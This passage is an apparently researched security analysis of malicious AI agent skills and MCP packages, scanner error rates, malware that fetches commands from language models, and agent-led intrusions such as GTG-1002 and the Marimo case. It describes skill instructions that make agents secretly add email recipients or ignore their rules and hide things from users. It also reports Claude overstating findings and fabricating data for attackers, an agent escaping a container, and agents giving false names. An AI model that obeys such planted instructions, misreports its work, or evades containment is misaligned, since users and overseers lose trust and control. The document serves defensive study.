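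Another skill, offered as an email helper, contained written instructions for the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages without asking or telling the user. Reverse engineering doesn't help here, because the harmful instructions are already in plain English and the user's own trusted agent carries them out.

The postmark-mcp package did almost the same thing in code. It was an unofficial copy of an MCP server from the email service Postmark, and its author published it on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Koi reports that 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports 1,643 downloads before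 the package was removed.

Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would reveal the added line. Network monitoring would probably have been less useful, because the package already sent email and an extra recipient doesn't necessarily create a new connection from the user's machine. The same is true of the email skill. To catch either one in a trial run, a tester would have to send a message and check who received it.

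Liu and colleagues report that 84% of the 632 weaknesses they labelled were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in executable code. The SKILL.md figure includes conventional attacks, such as commands that download malware, as well as attempts to manipulate the model. Instruction-level attacks, such as telling the agent to ignore its rules or hide something from the user, made up 33%.

Attacks on the agent's own instructions, goals or identity were much rarer in the ClawHub sample, where Guo and colleagues found them in only 12 of their 703 skills (1.7%). Guo and colleagues also describe a skill that added a hook to Claude Code's settings, so that the attacker's code ran at the start of every session even if the user never used the skill again. A security tool that checked only the operating system's usual start-up locations would not find the hook.

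A fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was one of the more conventional attacks. The security company HiddenLayer identified it on 7 May 2026. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information. According to HiddenLayer's report, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the attacker copied the original's description almost word for word and included a loading script that fetched and ran a password stealer on Windows. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) describes six stages between the script and the final program.

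The attack worked on people who followed the set-up instructions and didn't require an agent. Like ClawHavoc, it used instructions that made running malware look like part of an installation, and standard malware analysis could trace the whole attack. Download and like counts are poor evidence that a repository is safe if attackers can inflate them. This repository recorded 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated.

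### How scanners examine a skill

Scanners can combine three methods. One is code rules, which search files for known patterns, such as a script that downloads and runs another script. These rules are quick and consistent but ignore context. Liu and colleagues found that harmless text-matching functions and sample commands in documentation had triggered false alarms in Cisco's rule-based scanner.

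A language model can read the instructions and the scripts together and judge whether the requested actions fit the advertised task. This can catch the email skill, which contains no suspicious code. A trial run in an instrumented sandbox then shows what happens when someone uses the skill.

OpenClaw adopted the first two methods through a partnership with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of many antivirus engines. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no existing analysis, a language model reads the whole package, starting with SKILL.md. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily.

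OpenClaw acknowledges that malicious instructions in plain language don't trigger a virus signature. The language model is supposed to catch them, but it has to read the attacker's text, so it is also exposed to prompt injection.

ClawHub's scanners often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares a static analyser, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, which uses a language model, on 67,453 skills. All three flagged only 468 skills, and 82% of flags were not shared by another scanner. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally classed as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub classed as suspicious. This may be because VirusTotal mostly recognises known malware, while SkillSpector flags skills that ask for more access than their purpose seems to need.

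To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the labellers thought needed human review, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for the static analyser. The labellers also thought that 24% of the skills no scanner flagged needed review. A skill can need review without being malicious, and these rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could match to a registry version.

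### Measured error rates

Guo and colleagues ran a larger test with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular benign ones. They took only 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model to cover kinds of attack that are rare in practice. The table shows four of the scanners.

| Scanner | Caught, all 3,944 | Caught, 703 from ClawHub | False alarms on 4,000 benign skills |
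|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2.1%) |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (36.6%) |

VirusTotal did well on the real skills because most of them delivered malware. It caught 99% of the ones that delivered malware but only 9% of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Its low number of false alarms is also less impressive because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal.

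The scanner with the highest detection rate, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but raised false alarms on 937 benign ones, or 23%. This false alarm rate is a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. If the scanner had the same error rates on the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, and only their 157 confirmed cases were malicious, it would catch about 154 of them and raise about 23,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 150 would be real. The benign skills in the test were deliberately hard, so the false alarm rate in practice might be lower, but even a rate of 1% would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms.

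Tools built for related problems did worse. GuardDog, which looks for malicious software packages, caught only 15% of the malicious skills, while Attention Tracker, which looks for prompt injection, flagged every benign skill. *SkillScreen* (2026), a more specialised design, scores only a skill's written instructions and sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer. It leaves other tools to detect harm that exists only in bundled code.

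### Why a clean trial run proves little

A trial run can answer questions that reading a skill leaves open. Guo and colleagues checked their generated skills by giving a real coding agent a request that matched each skill's advertised purpose, then recording system calls and file changes for up to six minutes. Successful attacks in code left a median of seven matching traces. Decoy credentials can provide clearer evidence, since a calculator tool doesn't need to send a login key to an outside server.

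Attacks in written instructions are harder to confirm this way. Guo and colleagues write that these attacks leave no system-call trace, and they used a second language model to judge the agent's reply. That is reasonable for an attack that only changes the agent's answer. But if the instructions make the agent copy a private file, the kernel does record the copying, and the record is hard to interpret because the agent could also have copied the file for a legitimate reason.

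A clean run is much weaker evidence that a skill is safe than a harmful run is that it is malicious, because a skill can be written to act only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues describe one that downloaded its second stage only outside working hours, with administrator rights, and on a machine with a production server's name. Two others did nothing until they received a codeword. Liu and colleagues also stopped each run after 60 seconds, which left little time for delayed behavior to appear.

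To estimate what they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They concluded that 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers and another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If the first figure held for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 3,850 more skills would be malicious, nearly 25 times the confirmed number.

That estimate deserves caution. The reviewers classed only 4.9% of the sample as legitimate security tools, but the paper also says that most of the 605 unconfirmed skills with warning signs were benign. Those benign skills alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed group. In an appendix, the paper calls the number of dormant threats unknown. It is safer to treat the 157 as a minimum.

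Even without a hidden trigger, an agent may follow a malicious instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. If harm appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For harm that appears in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 runs all show no harm is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, a tester needs 59 runs if it appears in 5% of runs and 299 if it appears in 1%.

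Liu and colleagues ran each candidate three to five times. If a candidate caused harm in 5% of runs, they would miss it 86% of the time with three runs and 77% of the time with five. The median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads in June 2026. If each download led to one use, a 5% rate would still mean about 26 harmful runs.

Running all 98,380 skills 59 times each, at one minute per run, would take about 11 years of container time, plus the cost of the model. Researchers can spread the runs over many machines, but the total expense helps explain why they filter skills first and run only the suspicious ones. This makes the filter a weak point, because a malicious skill that it misses may never be run. Of the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, Liu and colleagues describe trial runs for only about 150, a random sample they used as benign examples.

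More runs also don't help if the harm can't occur under the test conditions. A skill that does harm only on a production server won't do any in a container that doesn't resemble one, even if the tester runs it 59 times. Testers can vary the date, machine name, account rights and number of sessions, but they have to guess which condition the attacker chose.

The result also applies only to what they tested. A new version can add harmful code, as postmark-mcp's did, though a new scan might catch it. A skill that downloads part of its content from the attacker's server is harder to recheck, because the attacker can replace that content after the test without changing any file in the registry.

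## Malware that asks a language model for its commands

Some malware gets part of its harmful code from a language model while it runs. It sends the model a prompt and executes the commands or scripts that the model returns. An analyst who examines the file beforehand can't find those commands, because the model hasn't written them yet.

Most known examples date from 2025, and attackers have used only some of them.

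| Program | What it requests from a model | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collect system details and documents | Real attacks on Ukrainian government bodies |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for more secrets on the victim's computer | Real attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept from a university |
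| MalTerminal | Ransomware or a remote-control program | No evidence of use |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs other malware | Probably a proof of concept |

### The known cases

*UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), from Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, disclosed LameHug in July 2025. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, reports that attackers used a compromised email account to pose as a ministry official. The attachment contained a program disguised as a document. The program collected details of the computer's hardware, processes and network connections, then copied office documents from the user's main folders and sent everything to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group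 controlled by Russian special services.

LameHug contained written descriptions of these steps and sent them to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model available through Hugging Face, to get the commands that ordinary spyware would already contain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that LameHug executed the replies without checking them, and that it was the first malware Google had seen querying a model in live operations. LameHug posed as an image generator, which gave it an apparent reason to contact Hugging Face.

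LameHug's requests already specified what to collect, which folders to search and where to put the results, so the language model only had to write the commands. A short conventional script could have done the same job. LameHug shows that a state-backed group was willing to use the technique, but not that the model gave the group a new ability.

PromptLock used its model for more tasks. ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, found samples of it on VirusTotal and announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. A week later, ESET added that researchers at New York University had contacted the company about a very similar prototype. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains that the researchers had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, where ESET found it. The program doesn't work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's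 *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the PromptLock prototype works. The program examines the machine, picks out valuable files, acts on them and writes a ransom note, asking the model for a script or a judgement at each stage. It sends the result of each script back to the model, which decides whether the script worked and suggests corrections if it didn't. PromptLock can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar computer, while LameHug runs whatever it receives.

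Raz and colleagues claim that this variation makes traditional defences ineffective. That claim is open to doubt because their threat model assumes that the attacker has already infected the machine and excludes any attempt to evade EDR. They also set out to record the behavioural signals of each stage so that others could build better defences.

Google discovered PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other software), in June 2025. It was designed to keep changing its own code to evade antivirus signatures. One version periodically asked Google's Gemini model for code that antivirus software would not recognise, but the author had switched off the function that would have applied that code. Another asked Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program. The author had also limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a victim's device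 or network in that state, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

The newest named family is HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes. It requests source code from Gemini, compiles the reply and runs it in memory. The generated code only downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google suspects that one person or a small group of modest skill was still testing the idea, because a single account had uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal.

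Some samples query a model but do little with the reply. Unit 42 examined a password stealer that asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for the names of evasion techniques and logged them, but never carried out the techniques. An analyst who finds a model request in a program therefore still has to trace the reply through the code to see whether the program executes it.

### What is missing from the file

Ordinary malware can also hide its harmful code from static analysis by encrypting it or downloading it after infection, as the ClawHavoc malware did. An analyst can usually recover encrypted code from the file itself. Downloaded code is stored on a server that the attacker controls, but every victim may receive the same copy. Once one analyst obtains that copy, others can recognise it by its hash or distinctive byte sequences.

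A model can write different code for each victim, or each time the program runs on the same machine, so a signature taken from one copy may never match another. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* warns that indicators of compromise could therefore vary with each execution. The code also comes from a legitimate company's server, which many organisations can't simply block.

The generated code is mainly what becomes harder to detect, because the program that requests it is still an ordinary file. ESET published the hashes of seven PromptLock samples, four for Linux and three for Windows, and gave them detection names as usual. Antivirus software can recognise those files however much the generated scripts vary.

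PROMPTFLUX was meant to remove this weakness by rewriting the requesting program too. But every hour it asked Gemini for a rewrite that kept the original access key, the decoy installer and the instructions for the next rewrite. The program could not keep working without these parts, so they could have helped an analyst link one version to the next.

Static analysis can still show which model the program contacts, what it requests, and whether it passes the reply to a shell, a compiler or a script interpreter. The malware author's purpose can also be easier to find. Compiled code rarely reveals it without hours of reverse engineering, but LameHug's requests described in plain English the information and documents to collect.

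### Searching for keys and prompts

A program that uses a commercial model normally needs an API key, a string that identifies the paying account to the provider. It also needs a prompt. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for unknown malware by looking for these keys and prompts.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain in *LABScon25 Replay* that some providers' keys have a recognisable structure. OpenAI's, for example, contain a fixed identifier in encoded form. The researchers wrote YARA rules, which search files for patterns of text or bytes, to match these structures and ran them on a year of samples in VirusTotal. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys.

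Most of these files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, as Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports. So a key alone is a poor sign of malware. According to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, the researchers narrowed the search by looking for files with several keys. A malware author might include spares in case the provider revokes one.

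The team also searched for text structured like a prompt and had a small language model judge whether each prompt was malicious. This helped them find MalTerminal, a Windows program that asked GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro think it may be the earliest known malware of this kind. It relied on a model address that OpenAI deprecated in November 2023 (discussed in a blog post by lucasdbrown), so its author probably wrote it before then. There is no evidence that anyone deployed it, and it may have been a tool for testing defences (The Hacker News, 2025).

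Malware can also use prompts that look harmless. HONESTCUE's prompts asked for small, generic programs, and Google considers it unlikely that anyone would call them malicious without knowing where they came from. A classifier that reads only the prompts would probably not flag them. The surrounding code provides the missing context, because it compiles the language model's reply and runs it without the user's knowledge.

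The method works best against careless authors. An attacker can encrypt the key and prompt inside the file or download them later, and Google reports that newer LameHug samples are already harder to read. QUIETVAULT doesn't need a key. It steals login tokens for GitHub and npm, then looks for other secrets using AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer and billed to the victim's account.

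### Running a program whose commands change

Dynamic analysis recovers the missing code, but only the version the model wrote during that run, and the next run may produce a different one.

Suppose an analyst runs a program like LameHug twice. The model returns a command that lists the computer's processes with a traditional Windows utility in the first run and with PowerShell in the second. The process trees differ, and a detection rule written for the first command would miss the second. But in both runs, an unfamiliar program contacts a model provider, starts a system tool, reads the user's documents and sends data to an outside server. A rule based on that sequence would catch both runs, because the attacker needs most of those steps to achieve their goal.

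PromptLock is harder to characterise because its model also influences what the program does. ESET reports that the program determines on its own whether to steal or encrypt data. A run that only copies files therefore doesn't rule out encryption on another computer. Testers would need to vary the machine's contents, for example by imitating a personal laptop and then a company server.

The provider can change the results too. PROMPTFLUX requested the latest stable version of a Gemini model, so two analysts could run the same file a few months apart and get different code if Google had updated the model in between.

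Analysts therefore need to save each of the model's replies along with the usual record of processes, files and connections. The traffic is encrypted, but the program must decrypt the reply before running it, so an instrumented sandbox can capture the text at that point. PROMPTFLUX itself wrote Gemini's replies to a log file. An analyst can repeat the run by sending the program the saved reply from a simulated server.

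Running the malware again after an attack may produce different commands from those that ran on the victim's computer. Investigators therefore have to rely on whatever EDR or other monitoring recorded at the time, or on the model provider's records if it kept them. The provider's records can be valuable. Google describes an Iranian group that gave Gemini one of the group's own scripts to work on. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

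### When the model is unavailable

If a provider revokes the malware's key, the next request fails, and a program with no spare key or built-in commands has nothing to execute. The provider can disable every copy this way without access to the infected computers, which is rarely possible with conventional malware. LameHug was vulnerable to this, although it could still have kept or sent anything it had already collected.

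A revoked key also makes a sample harder to study, as does a sandbox with no internet access. In either case, the program may make one failed request and stop, and an automated system could classify it as harmless because it received no instructions. The analyst should treat the failed request as a finding and then supply a working model or a simulated reply. Any resulting commands show what the program can do with an answer, but the original model might have written different ones.

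Unit 42 describes a related difficulty with a dropper that queried a model about whether it was safe to run. If the reply in a test environment is no, the analyst may never see the payload. Older malware makes this decision with fixed checks, which an analyst can find in the code and bypass. A model's reply is harder to predict, but the analyst can replace it with one that lets the malware run.

Attackers can reduce their dependence on one key. Google believes that LameHug used stolen Hugging Face tokens, and describes a black market for stolen access to models. Attackers can replace stolen keys, but malware with a key written into its file also needs a way to receive the new one.

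Raz and colleagues used open models partly because commercial providers block requests for ransomware and revoke the accounts behind them. An attacker can run an open model on a private server, where no provider can switch it off. But the malware still has to contact that server, and defenders can block it like any other control server.

The remaining option is to run the model on the victim's own computer, which would remove the outside connection. ESET described PromptLock's model as local, but the model wasn't part of the program. The compiled prototype was only about 10 megabytes, far too small to hold a 20-billion-parameter model, and it sent requests to a separate model server. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company Recorded Future found no confirmed case of malware that carries its own model and runs it on the victim's machine.

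### Traffic to the model

Sophos considers outbound traffic to AI services one of the few reliable ways to detect malware like LameHug. This traffic is a useful clue when the program sending it has no plausible reason to use a model. For example, a program disguised as a PDF attachment should not contact these services, though a developer's coding agent does so all day. The monitor has to identify which process made the connection, because a record showing only that the computer contacted Hugging Face would look the same in both cases.

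This evidence is limited because QUIETVAULT's model requests come from a legitimate tool that the user installed, so the process name looks normal. The process tree might show that an unfamiliar script started the tool. Akamai, a network and security company, also found malware that disguised its ordinary control traffic as requests to a model. Traffic that looks like a request for AI-written commands may therefore carry ordinary instructions from an attacker.

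Sophos's phrase also understates the other evidence. LameHug read many documents, gathered copies in one place and sent them to a server unrelated to the model. EDR can detect each of those steps whether a person or a model wrote the commands. Defenders can use the traffic to the model to strengthen a suspicion, but they don't have to depend on it.

### How new the threat is

In November 2025, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", citing five malware families. Two, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock, were experimental. A third, FRUITSHELL, was in real use, but its prompts were intended to mislead AI-based security tools, and Google doesn't describe it as requesting commands from a model. Only LameHug and QUIETVAULT therefore supported the claim that attackers were using models during live operations. Three months later, Google wrote that it had seen no AI-enabled malware technique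 revolutionize the threat landscape.

Sophos reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from its investigations and data from more than 625,000 customers. It found that AI was speeding up familiar operations and that evidence of entirely novel attack types was "limited rather than absent". It distinguishes between malware written with AI, attacks that use AI at run time, and intrusions in which an AI agent does much of the work for a human. Sophos considers the agent-led intrusions rare. LameHug belongs to the run-time group.

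MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, calls LameHug the first known malware to build a language model into its attack, but lists its actions under existing techniques. LameHug steals documents as earlier spyware did, but gets its commands from a language model. This makes it a new problem for signature-based detection more than a new kind of attack. PromptLock has a better claim to novelty because it can correct its own failures and choose its targets, but it has only done so in a laboratory.

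Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) argues that AI changes how malware is written but not how it executes. Of 405 samples connected with AI, about 97% appeared only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. The other 12 appeared on customers' computers, and ordinary detection methods caught all of them.

These figures are good evidence that most AI-related samples never reach a victim, but weak evidence about malware that queries a model. Unit 42 included any sample with AI in its function, delivery or branding, and it doesn't describe any of the five families found on customers' computers as contacting a model while running. Most of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe a model helped to write. The endpoint data also ends in June 2025, just before CERT-UA reported LameHug. Unit 42 searched for the hashes of known files, which would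 miss a program that had rewritten itself.

So far, language models have most clearly helped attackers during malware development, before the malware reaches a victim. In May 2026, Sophos found a device inside a customer's network on which about a dozen AI agents were building malware and testing it against commercial EDR products. The agents did weeks of work in days, producing nearly 80 modules that covered more than 70 evasion techniques. They recorded almost universal success in their notes, but Sophos said the evidence didn't fully support this. The person behind the operation later deployed ransomware and stole data, but Sophos found no sign of a model inside the deployed malware.

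Sophos could establish the agents' role only because the attacker had left the development system where investigators could examine it. Malware written with a model's help usually contains no proof of that help, so Sophos expects AI-assisted attacks to be more common than any security company can show. Malware that queries a model while running leaves more evidence, including a prompt, the address it contacts and often an API key. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore somewhat better evidence that this kind of malware is still rare. However, programs like QUIETVAULT, which use the victim's own AI tools, would be the easiest to miss.

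## Intrusions carried out by AI agents for human attackers

Malware such as LameHug gets commands from a model, but its author has already planned the steps. An attacker can instead give an agent a target and let it plan many of the steps. Two cases provide evidence of such attacks. In 2025, Anthropic found the espionage campaign GTG-1002 in its own service logs. In 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig used records from the victim's side to reconstruct an intrusion through a vulnerable Marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code.

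### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

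The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, with MCP servers that connected it to ordinary, mostly open-source tools for security testing. The framework split each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so each request looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences.

Human operators chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and tested whether they could be exploited. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human's part took 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting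 a database, and human review took 5 to 20 minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It doesn't define a unit of tactical work, so the figure is hard to interpret. Claude's share would be very high if Anthropic counted requests, but much lower if it counted important decisions.

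The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls this the hardest part and says it took a lot of human effort, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the framework.

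Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The false claims are also a problem for investigators, because a transcript in which Claude reports stealing a password doesn't prove that it did.

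### The Marimo intrusion

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker exploited a known flaw in a Marimo notebook reachable from the internet, collected two cloud credentials from the machine, and used them to retrieve a login key from an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. That key opened a bastion server, a gateway to an internal network, and from there the attacker copied an internal database.

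| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the notebook |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen cloud credential |
| 19:26:52 | First request for the stored login key |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the bastion server |
| 19:32:23 | End of the bastion sessions |

The intrusion took about 69 minutes by this timeline, although Clark writes in his summary that it took less than an hour. He also mentions a four-minute gap between the theft of the cloud credentials and their first use, but in the timeline that gap is about an hour. He may have meant the four minutes between the first use of a cloud credential and the first login to the bastion server. The timeline is the safer source because it includes a time for each event.

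Clark attributes only the work after the initial break-in to an agent. Most of his evidence comes from the last 113 seconds, when the attacker ran eight sessions on the bastion server from six network addresses. He doesn't say whether the compromised system belonged to a customer or was a decoy. A decoy would probably have recorded the attacker's commands more fully than an ordinary company server.

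Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a separate intrusion through the same flaw on 29 May, during which the agent escaped from a container.

### What the provider and the victim can see

Anthropic could read the operators' instructions, Claude's tool calls and the output that the framework returned to Claude. These records showed directly that a model was involved and where humans approved the next stage. But Anthropic saw the victims' systems only through the framework's output. Its logs would also miss anything an operator did by hand or with another company's model, so the human share of the work is harder to measure than Claude's.

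Sysdig could see which commands the attacker ran, when, from which addresses and against which systems, but no prompts, model names or human approvals. The hour between the theft of the cloud credentials and their first use is therefore unexplained. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another, but a human could also have been reviewing them, as the GTG-1002 operators did at the same stage. Investigators can't determine which happened from the victim's logs, though they might be able to from a model provider's.

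When an agent carries out an attack, investigators still have to establish who directed it. For GTG-1002, Klein points to the choice of targets and to similarities with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups. He also told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. An agent can run at any hour, so this schedule also suggests that the campaign still depended on people working alongside it.

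Attackers' methods may become a weaker clue to their identity. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that groups using AI agents could come to use similar techniques, which would make them harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

### Could a script or a skilled team have done it?

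Clark accepts that sophisticated scripts can also be fast, run sessions in parallel and spread their traffic over many addresses. He asks instead whether the attacker wrote the commands beforehand or composed them during the attack. Most of the proposed signs of an agent could have another explanation.

| Proposed sign | Could a script produce it? | Could a skilled team produce it? |
|---|---|---|
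| Fast pace | Yes, often faster than an agent | Only with automation |
| Parallel sessions | Yes | Yes |
| Redundant requests | Yes, through retries or parallel copies | Yes, with the same tools |
| Use of one command's output in the next | Yes, if its author knew what form the output would take | Yes, as normal practice |
| Adaptation after errors | Only to errors its author anticipated | Yes, but usually more slowly |
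| Commands formatted for a program to read | Yes | Yes, but unlikely when typing by hand |

The redundant requests are weak evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack. The attacker asked AWS for stored secrets 12 times in 22 seconds from 11 IP addresses. Clark attributes this to the attacker's use of Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs in many locations, but a script could have used the same service. The pattern is more useful for detection, because a rule that groups requests by credential would show many addresses using the same one within seconds. Counting requests per address would miss it.

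Speed alone doesn't show that an AI agent carried out an intrusion. Anthropic argues that several operations per second prove that GTG-1002 used an autonomous model. That rate rules out a person typing each prompt, but a simple program can also send prompts in bulk. Sysdig cites the absence of hesitation and latency as signs of an agent in one of its cases, but a fixed script doesn't hesitate either, and a model adds latency because it needs time to write each command.

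Clark gives times for five blocks of bastion commands in the Marimo intrusion, and they are 8 to 22 seconds apart. Those gaps are long for a script running short commands and short for a person working out what to type, so they fit an agent fairly well. A script with deliberate delays could also produce them.

These times weaken one of Clark's arguments. One block began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." Clark argues that a prepared script would not contain such a remark, and that a person could not have typed it while running sessions from six addresses at a "sub-second cadence". But he also writes that the attacker sent one block every ten seconds, and programmers do leave comments in scripts. The remark does sound more like planning during an attack than like a label in a finished script, but a person could have been doing the planning.

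Clark also argues that the attacker improvised the database theft. Nothing on the bastion server identified the application that used the database, yet the attacker copied six tables whose names mostly suited Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Langflow has no table called "credential", one of the six, so Clark infers that a model guessed the name. However, the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one. If that request worked, the attacker didn't need to guess, and a script looking for words such as "credential" could have chosen the same tables. Clark publishes the commands but not their output, so readers can't tell whether the request worked.

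The formatting of the commands is better evidence of an agent. The commands put separators between results, limited the length of some output and bundled several database queries together. This suits an agent because its harness returns output as text, and the model can only read a limited amount at once. Clark concedes that well-written human scripts can have any one of these features. But the attacker also used a password found moments earlier, and the combination makes an agent the most likely explanation.

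Another possible explanation is that a person asked a chatbot for each block of commands and pasted it in. That would account for the formatting, the comment and perhaps the pace. The victim's records would look much the same, but the person would have made more of the decisions.

Evidence that the attacker adapted after errors could help rule out a script, but the published Marimo commands don't show a failure followed by a correction. Sysdig's later case, a June 2026 ransomware operation it calls JadePuffer, may provide stronger evidence. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) says the agent retried failed steps. Scripts can retry too, so the useful evidence would be a change of approach that fits a specific, unexpected error.

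The security company Expel objects to the claim that JadePuffer was fully agentic, because a human still directed the model. CyberScoop reports that the agent didn't carry out every step.

### Decoys that identify an agent

A defender can get better evidence by designing a decoy to elicit it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that offered fake credentials but first asked the visitor for revealing information. One service required the model's name as part of an ordinary-looking connection procedure. The service also required written justifications, because models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The method picked the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

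Other decoys help identify the harness. Some harnesses mask part of a password in a tool's output before the model reads it. If the visitor then tries to log in with the masked password, this kind of harness probably processed the output, because a person who had seen the full password would have no reason to use the masked one. Another decoy keeps a request waiting and measures how long the harness takes to give up. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, these tests identified the right one in 92% of runs.

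The names agents give are not reliable by themselves. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to hide their identity, the names became even less informative, but the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

The experiments test whether a defender can tell which agent is attacking, assuming that the attacker is an agent. The 90% figure is therefore not the chance that a suspected agent is one. To estimate that, a defender would also need to know how often scripts and human attackers trigger the same tests. Such decoys also can't help with an intrusion like the Marimo case after it has ended, when only the records remain.

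### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's 2025 report because it contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were "off-the-shelf" and already had detections. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". According to the AI Incident Database, the security news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

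Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release them publicly. This sharing may have helped some of the likely targets, but it didn't let independent researchers check the account. Outside checks are especially valuable here because Anthropic sells the model and is the only party with the full logs.

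However, indicators such as an attacker's network addresses would only have let another organisation search its own records and confirm that an intrusion had happened. They would not have shown whether Claude had done 80% of the work or 20%. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for evidence on that question, including prompts, code samples, failures and the number of human interventions.

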